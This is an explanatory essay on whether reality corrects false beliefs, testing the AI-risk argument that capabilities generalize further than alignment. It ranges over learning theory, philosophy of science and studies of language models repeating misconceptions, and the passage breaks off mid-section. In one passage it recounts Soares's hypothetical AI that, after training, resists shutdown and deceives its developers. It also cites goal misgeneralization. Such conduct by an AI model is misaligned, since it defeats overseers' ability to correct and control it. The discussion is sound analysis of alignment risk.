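# False Beliefs That Reality Never Corrects

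## What is the claim that reality corrects beliefs but not values?

Some researchers who expect advanced artificial intelligence to be dangerous base part of their case on a difference between beliefs and values. If an AI system has a false belief, it will make bad predictions and its plans will fail, and training will then move the belief closer to the truth. Bad values are not corrected this way. A system can understand chemistry perfectly and still have a terrible goal, and that goal will not change the result of any experiment. These researchers infer that when AI systems face situations unlike their training, their skills will keep working but their good behaviour may not continue. The usual summary is that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

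The claim that reality corrects beliefs can be checked, though it may look too obvious to need a defence. People hold many false beliefs that decades of experience have not corrected, and psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied how such beliefs survive.

### What training does

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers choose a measure of error, the *loss*, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A language model spends most of its early training predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, the loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. The loss grows without limit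 as *p* approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

The algorithm that does the adjusting is *gradient descent*. At each step it works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the list of slopes of the loss, and η for a small step size. Training repeats this step many times.

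In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts and receives a *reward*, a score for how well it did, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score may come from a video game, a program that checks mathematical answers, or human raters.

Both methods work on what the model does. *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the dangers of AI from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stresses this. It says that AIs are "grown" and not designed, and that a loss function can score only observable behaviour. Developers have no comparable tool for placing a particular goal inside a model or verifying that the goal is there.

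This debate uses several ordinary words in narrower senses. A *belief* is a state of a person or model that represents the world as being a certain way and shapes predictions, statements or actions. Calling a state a belief does not imply that its holder is conscious. A *policy* is the learned or programmed rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. A situation is *off-distribution* for a learner when it is unlike the situations in training, as a Norwegian snowstorm is for a driving system trained only in California. Something a learner has acquired *generalizes* when it carries over to such situations.

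*Capabilities* are the abilities a system uses to get results, such as predicting, planning, writing code, and working out what is going on. *Alignment* is how well what the system pursues matches what its developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

Distinguishing beliefs from values takes care because a value can itself be the subject of a belief. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the distinction with jokes. An alien could learn to calculate which remarks humans find funny, and its answers would be right or wrong. But if it calculated correctly and still didn't share the delight humans take in a joke, it would not be making a mistake.

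### Yudkowsky's argument in item 21

Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, gave the argument its best-known form. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will by default kill everyone. Item 21 takes up two paragraphs. It comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Questions about the world have roughly one answer. What the environment is like, how to find out about it, which outputs would bring about which results: each of these has "a single bucket of answers", and even a simple training process pushes a system into the bucket.
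2. Training penalizes wrong predictions and broken ways of updating. The error raises the loss, and gradient descent repairs it in a way that fits easily with whatever else the system has learned about prediction.
3. Many different goals fit the same training record. A system can do what its developers want on every case they test and still pursue something that departs from their wishes on a wider range of cases.
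4. Therefore capabilities generalize further than alignment, once capabilities start to generalize far.

Premise 2 covers both particular false beliefs and faults in how a model forms beliefs. Suppose a forecasting model falsely believes that it never rains in Manchester in July. This belief makes its forecasts worse only on wet July days in Manchester. Now suppose the model gives too little weight to new evidence of any kind. It will make bad forecasts about the weather in Manchester and Madrid, wheat prices, and election results, so almost everything it has to predict creates pressure to repair the fault. This is a large part of the argument's appeal, because training does not have to supply each true belief separately if it can supply a sound way of arriving at them.

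On Yudkowsky's view, no similar pressure acts on a *utility function*, the rule by which an agent ranks outcomes as better or worse. He writes that the choice of utility function has unbounded degrees of freedom, and that more than one is "reflectively coherent". Roughly, a goal is reflectively coherent if an agent that has it would keep it after thinking it over. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will decide to keep that goal, because it will make more paperclips if it does.

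A much-cited experiment shows how two different goals can fit the same training record. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and in every training level the coin was at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent had learned "go to the end of the level" instead of the intended "collect the coin". The two goals had always gone together in training, so the reward did not favor either one. The agent could still find its way through a level after the coin had moved. Researchers call this sort of failure *goal misgeneralization*.

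What people want is a fact about the world, so by premises 1 and 2 a capable AI system should get it right along with other facts. Yudkowsky's argument, including premise 3, therefore does not require AI systems to misunderstand what people want. MIRI gives the example of an ethics test, which an AI may answer just as its developers would like without having human values.

### Soares's version and the comparison with evolution

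Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, centres his post *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) on the same conclusion. He predicts that at some point a team will build an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without specific training for its most impressive feats. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn" and expects that the system's alignment will fail to generalize along with its capabilities.

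His explanation is that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", meaning that many different paths lead to them. Training on games, code and scientific problems all teaches the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every particular fact about adding apples. But these capabilities don't determine what the system optimizes for, and nothing comparably strong pulls that goal toward what the developers would prefer. Yudkowsky argues similarly in item 22 that general intelligence has a simple core and alignment does not.

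Soares illustrates the prediction with an invented company, OpenMind, whose staff train an AI in many simulated worlds. They successfully teach it to let certain characters remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give correct answers to moral dilemmas. They also train it out of a tendency to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the sharp left turn, the correction to its reasoning still holds, but the training to accept shutdown fails, and the AI begins to avoid being switched off, using deception when that helps.

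Both men rely heavily on human evolution, which Soares describes as the only real, observable example of intelligence being developed. For a very long time, natural selection favoured only *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. Yet the resulting humans do not try to maximize it. They have hunger, a liking for sweet and fatty food, and a desire for sex, all of which went along with fitness until humans could reason well enough to reshape their surroundings and invented junk food and condoms.

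Human abilities carried over well to new problems. Humans landed on the Moon, though none of their ancestors had gained a reproductive advantage from building rockets. Yudkowsky adds that the break with genetic fitness came late, rather than straight after the invention of farming. He says it came in a fast burst of technology that included contraception, when many of the conditions that had kept human behaviour in line with fitness failed at about the same time. He takes this as a warning that an AI's good conduct at a lower level of ability is poor evidence about its conduct at a higher one.

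The comparison also includes a claim about belief. Soares observes in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not at all eager to replace their love of good meals with a calculation about reproduction.

In August 2026, a post from the AI company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, restated the argument for current training methods. It argues that being smart lowers almost any loss a developer might choose, even a badly designed one. A model that was meant to memorize weather data but was accidentally given Spanish Wikipedia would still end up knowing more than before. The post describes the laws of physics and logic as an "omnipresent supervisor" and adds that smart agents tend to correct flaws in their own capabilities. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the rival view that the ability to judge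 outcomes is probably easy to learn and that alignment generalizes further.

### Beliefs that seem to escape

Item 21 states its premise about beliefs without limits. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," Yudkowsky writes, but he does not say how much the belief has to matter, how often it has to be tested against the world, or what happens if the error benefits whoever holds it. Soares is just as general about the lessons in accurate thinking. The Goodfire post is a little more careful, saying that almost any contact with almost any aspect of reality gives a learner some feedback toward being smarter.

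In ordinary life, a wrong belief often leads to no wrong prediction, or to one that carries no penalty, though the quoted sentence implies that both always follow. Four familiar kinds of false belief seem to go uncorrected.

An *idle belief* makes no difference to anything its holder does or has to predict. For example, suppose an accountant wrongly believes that a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. She will never stand on the Moon, and the belief doesn't affect how she prepares her clients' tax returns. Nothing she does will show her the mistake, though a friend may correct her.

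A false belief about *rare events* can yield predictions that come true for decades. Suppose a man is certain that his house cannot flood, when the real chance is 1 in 100 each year. If the years are independent, his chance of living there for thirty years without a flood is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent. Most people in his position would therefore see nothing in those thirty years to contradict their belief.

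A *self-serving belief* flatters or benefits its holder whether or not it is true. A salesman who sincerely but mistakenly thinks his firm makes the best vacuum cleaner on the market is more convincing than a colleague who has read the comparative tests. He constantly gets feedback in the form of higher commission, which rewards his error.

*Motivated reasoning* also protects some beliefs. Someone who reasons this way steers toward the conclusion they want instead of asking what is true. Suppose a father is sure that his son has stopped gambling. When cash disappears from a drawer, he decides that he miscounted, and when his son asks for a loan, he assumes it is for the rent. The evidence reaches him promptly and each piece costs him money, but he interprets it so that he never has to change his belief. In the terms of item 21, he has a broken belief-updater as well as a wrong belief, and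 according to premise 2, reality hits back at both. Soares's imaginary AI had a similar fault when it convinced itself that bad situations were unlikely, and in his story training permanently removes that fault.

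## What has to happen before reality corrects a belief?

The accountant, the man who trusts his house not to flood, the salesman and the father all keep their false beliefs, but for different reasons. Five things have to happen before reality corrects a belief:

1. The belief affects something its holder predicts or does. The accountant's belief about the Great Wall does not.
2. The situation that the belief concerns arises. The homeowner may live through thirty years without a flood.
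3. The cost of the error reaches the believer. When the salesman's vacuum cleaners disappoint, his customers pay.
4. The believer traces the cost to that belief. The father loses money and blames his own counting.
5. The believer survives and is able to revise. A skater who misjudges the ice on a deep lake may never get the chance.

### A rough measure of the pressure

The middle steps come in degrees, which suggests a simple way to compare beliefs. Multiply how often the situation arises by the loss from each error, then by the share of that loss that falls on the believer, then by the share of it that the believer puts down to the belief:

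corrective pressure = frequency × loss × share borne × share credited

Suppose a mechanic wrongly believes that a brake part made for one model of car also fits another. The job comes up once every ten weeks, and each mistake costs £100. He bears 80 per cent of this by redoing the work for free, and the customer bears the rest in lost time. When a car comes back with the part loose, the part is fairly clearly the problem, but he sometimes blames the supplier, so he attributes half the cost to his own belief. The weekly pressure is 0.1 × 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.

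A patient treats her migraines, which come every two weeks, with a useless remedy. Each migraine costs her £100 in lost work that an effective drug would have saved, and she bears all of that cost. But migraines vary a good deal on their own, and after a bad one she decides that she took the remedy too late, or that she would have felt even worse without it. If she attributes 2 per cent of the cost to the remedy, the pressure is 0.5 × 100 × 1 × 0.02 = 1. Her migraines come five times as often as the mechanic's awkward job, and her mistake costs her £50 a week against his £8, but the pressure on her belief is a quarter as strong.

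The formula is only an aid to thought, and its numbers are illustrative. Nobody has shown that people respond to the product of these four quantities. The four aren't independent either, since a very large loss makes most people look harder for its cause. The formula also leaves out errors that benefit the believer, like the salesman's, and it assumes the believer is still alive and able to learn. But it does show how a very low value for one quantity can cancel out high values for the others. For example, a voter's mistake about trade policy may go uncorrected because it costs the voter almost nothing, even if it helps cost the country billions.

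### Which belief was wrong?

Even careful scientists have trouble tracing a bad result to the belief responsible, so the patient's 2 per cent may not be due to carelessness. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, explained why in the early twentieth century. A physicist can't derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone, but has to combine it with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and a good deal of other theory. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* sets out the consequence as a short deduction. If the theory and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the predicted finding should appear. If it doesn't appear, the theory or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

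The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts Duhem's own example, an experiment on light. Newton's followers held that light consists of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment showed that it travels slower in water. Many people took this as the end of the particle theory, but Duhem replied that the result counted against the whole group of propositions from which Newton's followers had derived the prediction. Physicists sufficiently committed to the idea that light consists of particles could have kept it and changed another proposition in the group.

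Twice, when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers had to decide whether to blame Newton's theory or another assumption behind the prediction. In the case of Uranus, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers could not have known from the failed predictions alone that an undiscovered planet was the cause in the first case but not in the second.

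The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to everything people believe. In *Two dogmas of empiricism*, he wrote that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body" (Quine, 1951). A person can keep believing any statement, whatever happens, by changing their other beliefs drastically enough, if need be by claiming to have hallucinated. Quine thought, though, that people usually prefer to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible, so someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street will normally just stop believing the houses are there. That preference is sensible, but it protects any belief that many others depend on, whether or not it is true.

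*When Rituals Fail* describes the account of the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman, who argues that when people are highly confident in their main belief, it can be rational to blame a failure on an auxiliary assumption. For example, after a rainmaking ritual fails, the villagers suspect that somebody has broken a taboo.

Suppose the villagers are 95 per cent sure that the ritual works and 60 per cent sure that nobody has broken a taboo. They expect rain if both are true and no rain otherwise. After one dry day, according to probability theory, their confidence in the ritual should fall only to 88 per cent, while their confidence that nobody has broken a taboo should fall to 7 per cent.

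The effect of further failures depends on the excuse. If each performance carries an independent risk of a broken taboo, the villagers need another broken taboo to explain each failure, and their confidence in the ritual should drop to 75 per cent after two failures, 55 after three and 33 after four. But if they suspect a single hidden offender who spoils every performance, one excuse covers all the failures, and their confidence stays at 88 per cent however many dry days follow. So repetition can solve Duhem's problem, provided that the auxiliary assumptions vary from one test to the next.

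### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

The most exact version of the hope that evidence will eventually prevail is a theorem that the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. *Bayesian* learners begin with a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and update it by the rules of probability. Suppose two such learners watch the same endless stream of observations, and their priors agree on what is possible, meaning that neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks might happen. Then each can be certain that their predictions will converge, both for the next observation and for the entire future. The largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero.

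QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. A sceptic starts by giving heads a probability of about 0.11, and an optimist about 0.89. After 600 simulated tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. They disagree more about the whole infinite sequence of future tosses, where their probabilities for some event still differ by 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start. The theorem guarantees that such gaps eventually vanish, but it puts no limit on how long that takes.

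The condition on the priors is also stricter than it sounds. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 30 per cent of the time and another is certain of 70 per cent. No sequence of tosses will move either of them, because each gives every alternative a probability of zero, and updating only multiplies that zero by some number. The lecture's own example falls outside the theorem too. Both learners spread their belief smoothly over all possible coins, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, and QuantEcon has to use a different theorem to explain why they converge.

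Two learners can agree and both be wrong. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on its Bayesian reading, the theorem describes only what a Bayesian believes will happen to the forecasts. It becomes a result about correction by reality only if the second learner is replaced by the process that actually generates the observations, as Leike (2016) does in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner's prior gives some weight to this true process, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. In a world where all ravens are black, such a learner becomes ever more certain that they are, although it only ever sees a finite number of ravens.

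This does support Yudkowsky's premise, but it covers predictions and not every belief behind them. Suppose two villagers both expect the rain ritual to fail forever, one because he blames a hidden offender and the other because he thinks rituals don't bring rain. Their predictions already agree, so the theorem doesn't imply any further convergence, yet one of them is still wrong about why it stays dry.

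*Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) handles such cases by splitting the prior into an updatable part, about how the observed data are distributed, and a non-updatable part, about the structure that produces them. For example, if apples cost $1, oranges cost $2 and a shopper's bill is always $10, someone who sees only the totals can never tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

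Questions that the data cannot settle can still matter in practice. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) studies policy decisions in models of this kind and finds that a fully Bayesian decision rule depends on the part of the prior that data cannot revise, even with unlimited data. The paper recommends considering a range of priors instead, so that the choice of policy does not rest on a single unrevisable assumption.

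### Learners that predict and learners that act

Blackwell and Dubins's learners only observe, and a language model early in its training is in a similar position, since the next word of the text appears whatever the model predicted. Each situation comes up as often as the text contains it, and training immediately penalizes the model for the whole loss.

A learner that acts partly chooses its own evidence. Leike notes that an agent capable of learning will come to predict correctly how well its own policy does, but receives no evidence about the results of actions it never takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme case. It studies an idealized Bayesian agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Some priors make the agent expect disaster if it ever leaves its current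 machine. It can then stay forever at any machine that pays something on average, even a poor one, while its estimate of that machine's payoff becomes accurate. Leike and Hutter chose these priors to cause trouble, so their result shows that this can happen to a Bayesian agent, but not how often it happens to trained systems.

Acting also makes it harder to trace a bad result to its cause. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, calls this problem *credit assignment* and describes it as the field's core bottleneck. An AI agent may act and observe for 10 to more than 100 rounds before it receives a single score. If a false belief about a file ruined the twelfth round, the final score alone would not show which round went wrong. *TRACE* (2026) is one of several attempts to give agents feedback on each round as well as on the outcome.

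But an agent that acts can also run tests. Observing that aggressive children play more violent video games doesn't show which causes which, but changing how much the children play could. Leike points out that an agent that tries every action often enough gets evidence about all of them. Whether acting helps or hinders correction therefore depends a great deal on whether the agent tries actions it currently believes are bad.

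### Gradient descent and natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares draw much of their evidence from evolution, so it matters whether natural selection corrects errors in the same way as gradient descent. The mathematics is certainly similar. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a standard equation for the effect of selection on average traits, due to the biologist Russell Lande, as "literally gradient ascent", which is gradient descent turned upside down so that it climbs towards higher fitness. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both processes, and Bayesian updating too, into a single formula:

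Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The change in the parameters or traits, Δθ, depends on a force *f*, which is the slope of performance, and on a table of numbers *M* that rescales the force in each direction. The term *b* covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. Frank says this is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It does not specify which errors each process will reach, and the five steps show that the processes differ greatly in this respect.

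Gradient descent can adjust any parameter that affects the model's output, so in principle it can change any belief that alters a prediction in training. Natural selection has to work through genes. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a small, compressed genome has to produce an entire brain. Selection can improve how people form beliefs, but it has to leave most particular beliefs, such as those about rain in Manchester, to learning within a lifetime.

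The two processes also penalize different errors. Getting a date in Roman history wrong raises a language model's loss whenever the date comes up in its training text, even if the mistake would never hurt anyone. Selection penalizes only errors that reduce the number of surviving descendants, and a false belief about the stars may never have done that. But the language model's loss measures agreement with the text, so where the text repeats a popular mistake, getting the fact right raises the loss.

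Gradient descent and natural selection differ most in how they assign credit. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for every parameter, while selection can only compare whole organisms, each of which lives or dies with all its traits together. In Frank's formula, *M* contains the variances and covariances of those traits in the population. Suppose that careful storing of food raises fitness by 0.2 per unit, that a tendency to see intentions in the weather has no effect on fitness, and that the traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. One round of selection raises food storing by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and the tendency to see intentions by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The tendency spreads only because it is correlated with food storing. In plain gradient descent, a parameter with a slope of zero does not change. But gradient descent still cannot separate cues that always occur together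 in training, such as the coin and the end of the level.

An organism that makes a fatal mistake learns nothing from it, but its death changes the make-up of the next generation and in that sense corrects the population. A model in training can crash a simulated car a million times and improve after each crash, but its ability to revise has other limits. Frank notes that plain gradient descent typically reaches only the nearest peak of performance, so an error can last if every small change away from it makes results worse, even when a larger change would improve them. Once developers freeze the model's parameters at the end of training, later mistakes don't change them.

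## Can a belief that guides no action stay false for good?

Some false beliefs last because no observation could bear on them. Others last because the people who hold them never have a reason to run the easy test that would show they are false. The accountant's belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is testable, since an astronaut there could look. If she also believed that everything in the universe doubled in size last night, with every ruler and law of physics adjusted to match, no measurement could count against that belief.

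### Habits and expectations

The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce held in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that to believe something is essentially to have acquired a habit. In his view, two people who would act the same way in every situation have the same beliefs, even if they word them differently.

In 2007, fifteen years before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky applied a similar test to predictions. His essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* describes two people arguing over whether a tree that falls where nobody can hear it makes a sound. One says yes, because the air vibrates, and the other says no, because no brain processes the vibrations. If they walk into the forest together, both will expect to find the tree lying in the same place.

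A belief about the height of a building leads to particular expectations. Someone who drops a bowling ball from the top of a 120-metre building, and knows that gravity accelerates it at 9.8 metres per second per second, can expect the crash after √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or about 4.9 seconds. If they wrongly think the building is 60 metres tall, they will expect the crash after 3.5 seconds, and they can discover the mistake by timing the fall.

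Yudkowsky advises readers to "evict" beliefs that produce no expectations, which would be unnecessary if experience always removed them. He later claimed in item 21 that reality hits back at wrong predictions. Read strictly, that claim doesn't cover these beliefs, because they yield no predictions that could be wrong.

An untestable belief can still guide action. A man who believes that his late grandmother can hear him may talk to her every evening, and if he is wrong, he will never find out. But the error won't make any of his forecasts fail, so beliefs like his do little to weaken a claim about capabilities. The accountant's mistake is different because a quiz question could expose it at any time.

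### Beliefs that people profess

Some beliefs seem like they should guide action but mostly don't. A distinction that the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (1997) draws in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* can help explain them. An *intuitive* belief feels like plain knowledge. A woman who sees rain through the window takes an umbrella without asking herself why she thinks it is raining. People hold a *reflective* belief for reasons they have in mind, such as an argument or trust in whoever told them. A schoolboy may believe that E = mc² because his teacher said so, without being able to infer anything from it. A physicist can use the same equation, so reflective beliefs can be useful, but a person can also hold one without connecting it to much else.

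The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) drew a related distinction in *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief*. A factual belief, on his account, meets three conditions:

- It guides action in every setting. Someone who believes there is a chair in the way walks around it on Sundays and Mondays alike.
- It supplies the background for reasoning about other subjects.
- It tends to disappear when the evidence contradicts it.

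A *religious credence* guides action mainly in religious settings or when the person's identity is in question. It supports few inferences elsewhere and tends to survive contrary evidence. Van Leeuwen later added that people cannot choose their factual beliefs at will. He accepts that some believers hold religious doctrines as factual beliefs.

The philosopher Neil Levy replies in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* that a belief's subject does not predict how it affects what people do. In the studies he surveys, people also act on ordinary factual beliefs in some contexts and not in others, and their religious and supernatural beliefs often affect what they do. If Levy is right, reality may fail to correct a wider range of beliefs than Van Leeuwen's account suggests, because a belief about anything could go unused for most of its holder's life.

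In 1969, a false rumour spread in the French city of Orléans that Jewish shopkeepers were abducting young women from the fitting rooms of dress shops. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that the people who repeated the story did little about it, given what they claimed to believe.

The same thing happened with "Pizzagate", a 2016 rumour that the head of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign ran a child sex ring from a pizzeria in Washington. Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* contrasts the millions of people who spread the rumour with the one man who stormed the restaurant with an assault rifle. He shot open a door that he thought led to a dungeon and found a computer closet. An article in The Conversation describes Mercier's example of another believer, who left the pizzeria a bad online review that repeated the accusation and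 complained about the pizza.

Few people who thought children were locked in a basement would respond by criticizing the food. In Sperber's terms, the reviewer seems to have held the belief reflectively and the gunman intuitively. The gunman acted on his belief and so tested it, which the others never did.

But inaction is weaker evidence than it first appears. Some people who shared the rumour may have thought it only 10 per cent likely, expected the police to deal with it, or been afraid. The Conversation's article also argues that conspiracy theories are dangerous even if most believers never act on them.

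### Are these states beliefs at all?

One could reply that the reviewer never believed the accusation. Peirce's account supports this reply, and many philosophers would agree that someone who affirms a doctrine only in certain settings does not believe it in the usual sense. Some people who give false answers in surveys may similarly be expressing support for their party rather than reporting a belief.

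If a falsehood that nobody acts on doesn't count as a belief, then professed falsehoods are no exception to the rule that reality corrects beliefs. But the rule then can't predict which falsehoods people will go on repeating. This narrower definition of belief also suits AI systems badly, since making statements is often their whole job. A chatbot that gives a patient false medical advice has done harm whether or not it counts as believing the advice.

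The objection doesn't rule out the accountant's mistake either. She would act on it if she had the chance, by giving the wrong answer in a quiz or turning down a good bet. She has the sort of habit Peirce requires, but she has never had occasion to use it. So even on a strict definition of belief, a false belief can last a lifetime because the person never acts on it.

### Is anything idle for a model that predicts text?

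A language model in training can't avoid the topic of the Great Wall the way the accountant can. Its training text will include travel guides, trivia books and arguments between strangers, and its loss depends on how well it predicts every word of them. By this argument, every belief about a topic in the training text affects the loss, although a fact that appears only once has very little effect.

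The weakness of the argument is that the "right" word is whichever word somebody wrote. Suppose that 70 per cent of the passages that discuss whether the wall is visible from the Moon say yes, and 30 per cent say no. If a model has no other clue to which answer is coming and gives "yes" a probability of *p*, its average loss on that word is

−0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The average loss is lowest when *p* is 0.7, at about 0.61. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.01 would be much closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 3.23, more than five times as high, so gradient descent would push it back towards the popular mistake.

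A language model may answer a question with a popular error about the Moon even if it also represents the truth. To predict both chain emails and astronomy textbooks, it has to distinguish between kinds of text, and it could represent the truth and the error separately.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is likely given the text a model learned from. They distinguish it from an ordinary failure to learn, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). Training gave GPT-3 no incentive to make that mistake, so a larger model should make fewer like it. Imitative falsehoods, however, should become more common as models get better at predicting what people write.

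To test whether language models repeat common misconceptions, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58 per cent of them truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer.

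The test was somewhat tilted against the largest model, because the researchers threw out draft questions that it consistently answered correctly. But larger models did better than smaller ones on similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions, which supports the explanation that they were imitating human errors.

### Do newer models still repeat common misconceptions?

Those models date from 2021, and newer ones score far better. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models approach the human score on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA from 2025, but it also shows that this version is a poor measure of truthfulness. The team built a simple classifier that is not given the question and uses only six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and the number of negations. It distinguishes true answers from false ones with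 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the team had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers with these cues reversed, the classifier got every pair wrong.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 popular myths, such as the claim that we use only 10 per cent of our brains. People believed 63 per cent of the myths in one set of human results used for comparison and 51 per cent in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8 per cent, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 per cent, and GPT-4o accepted 24 per cent.

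Since the correct answer was always "false", a model that tended to answer "false" to any question would have done well without knowing any psychology. The models also accepted more myths when the user claimed to believe them. When Koopman and Zuccon supplied a model-written passage supporting each myth, Gemini's acceptance rate rose to 51 per cent, although Llama 4's stayed low at 4 per cent.

Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, report the opposite result for autism. On 28 statements, 178 people in Spain had an error rate of 36.2 per cent, while three models from May 2025 averaged 44.8 per cent. This evidence is weak because the paper's results for each statement imply an average human error rate of about 24 per cent, not 36.2, and the paper gives no such breakdown for the models. On balance, the newer models probably repeat well-known misconceptions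 less often than people do, at least when the question is neutral.

Predicting text does not necessarily favour the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability the models gave the correct solution with the total for all the wrong solutions the experiment could have generated. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution half the combined probability.

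A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the time when the errors were random, but 49 per cent of the time when every error followed the same false rule. With the false rule, the share stayed close to 50 per cent in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models also preferred the false rule more often when it was more common, in 72 per cent of comparisons when it supplied 60 per cent of the solutions and in 90 per cent when it supplied 80 per cent.

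Popular misconceptions are more like the single false rule than like random errors, because people who are wrong about the Great Wall all make the same mistake. But Krestnikov's models are tiny by commercial standards, and the problems they were given are artificial. One false rule of a different design also lost slightly to the truth, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

Newer models may have improved because their training text contains more debunkings of famous myths than endorsements. Koopman and Zuccon could not check this because most developers do not disclose their training data. Later training on goals other than imitating web text, which Lin and colleagues had recommended, may also have helped. In either case, people corrected the models by writing better text or choosing better goals. Models would get no such help with a misconception that nobody has debunked.

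### The farmer and the navigator

Whether a belief guides action depends on what its holder has to do. A farmer who thinks the Earth is flat can plough as well as his neighbours, because the Earth's surface drops only about 2 centimetres below a straight, level line across a 500-metre field. The drop over a distance *d* is roughly *d*²/2*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres. Across 100 kilometres of sea it is about 785 metres, so a navigator with the same belief will expect to see a 500-metre hill on the far shore and not find it. People who leave navigation to others can more easily keep the belief separate from the rest of their lives, as even vocal flat-earthers do, according to an UnHerd article on Mercier's work.

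A more general agent should therefore have a smaller share of idle beliefs. Suppose a false belief matters to 1 in 100 kinds of task, and an agent takes on different kinds at random. After 10 kinds, the chance that the belief has never mattered is 0.99 to the power of 10, or about 90 per cent. After 500 kinds, it is about 0.7 per cent. But some of those tasks may come up only after training has ended, when a failure no longer changes the belief that caused it.

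## Can an agent succeed with a false picture of how things work?

A farmer can plough well with a false belief about the shape of the Earth because ploughing hardly depends on it. People can also do a job well while misunderstanding the thing they are working on. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* covers a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and his colleagues that shows how this can happen.

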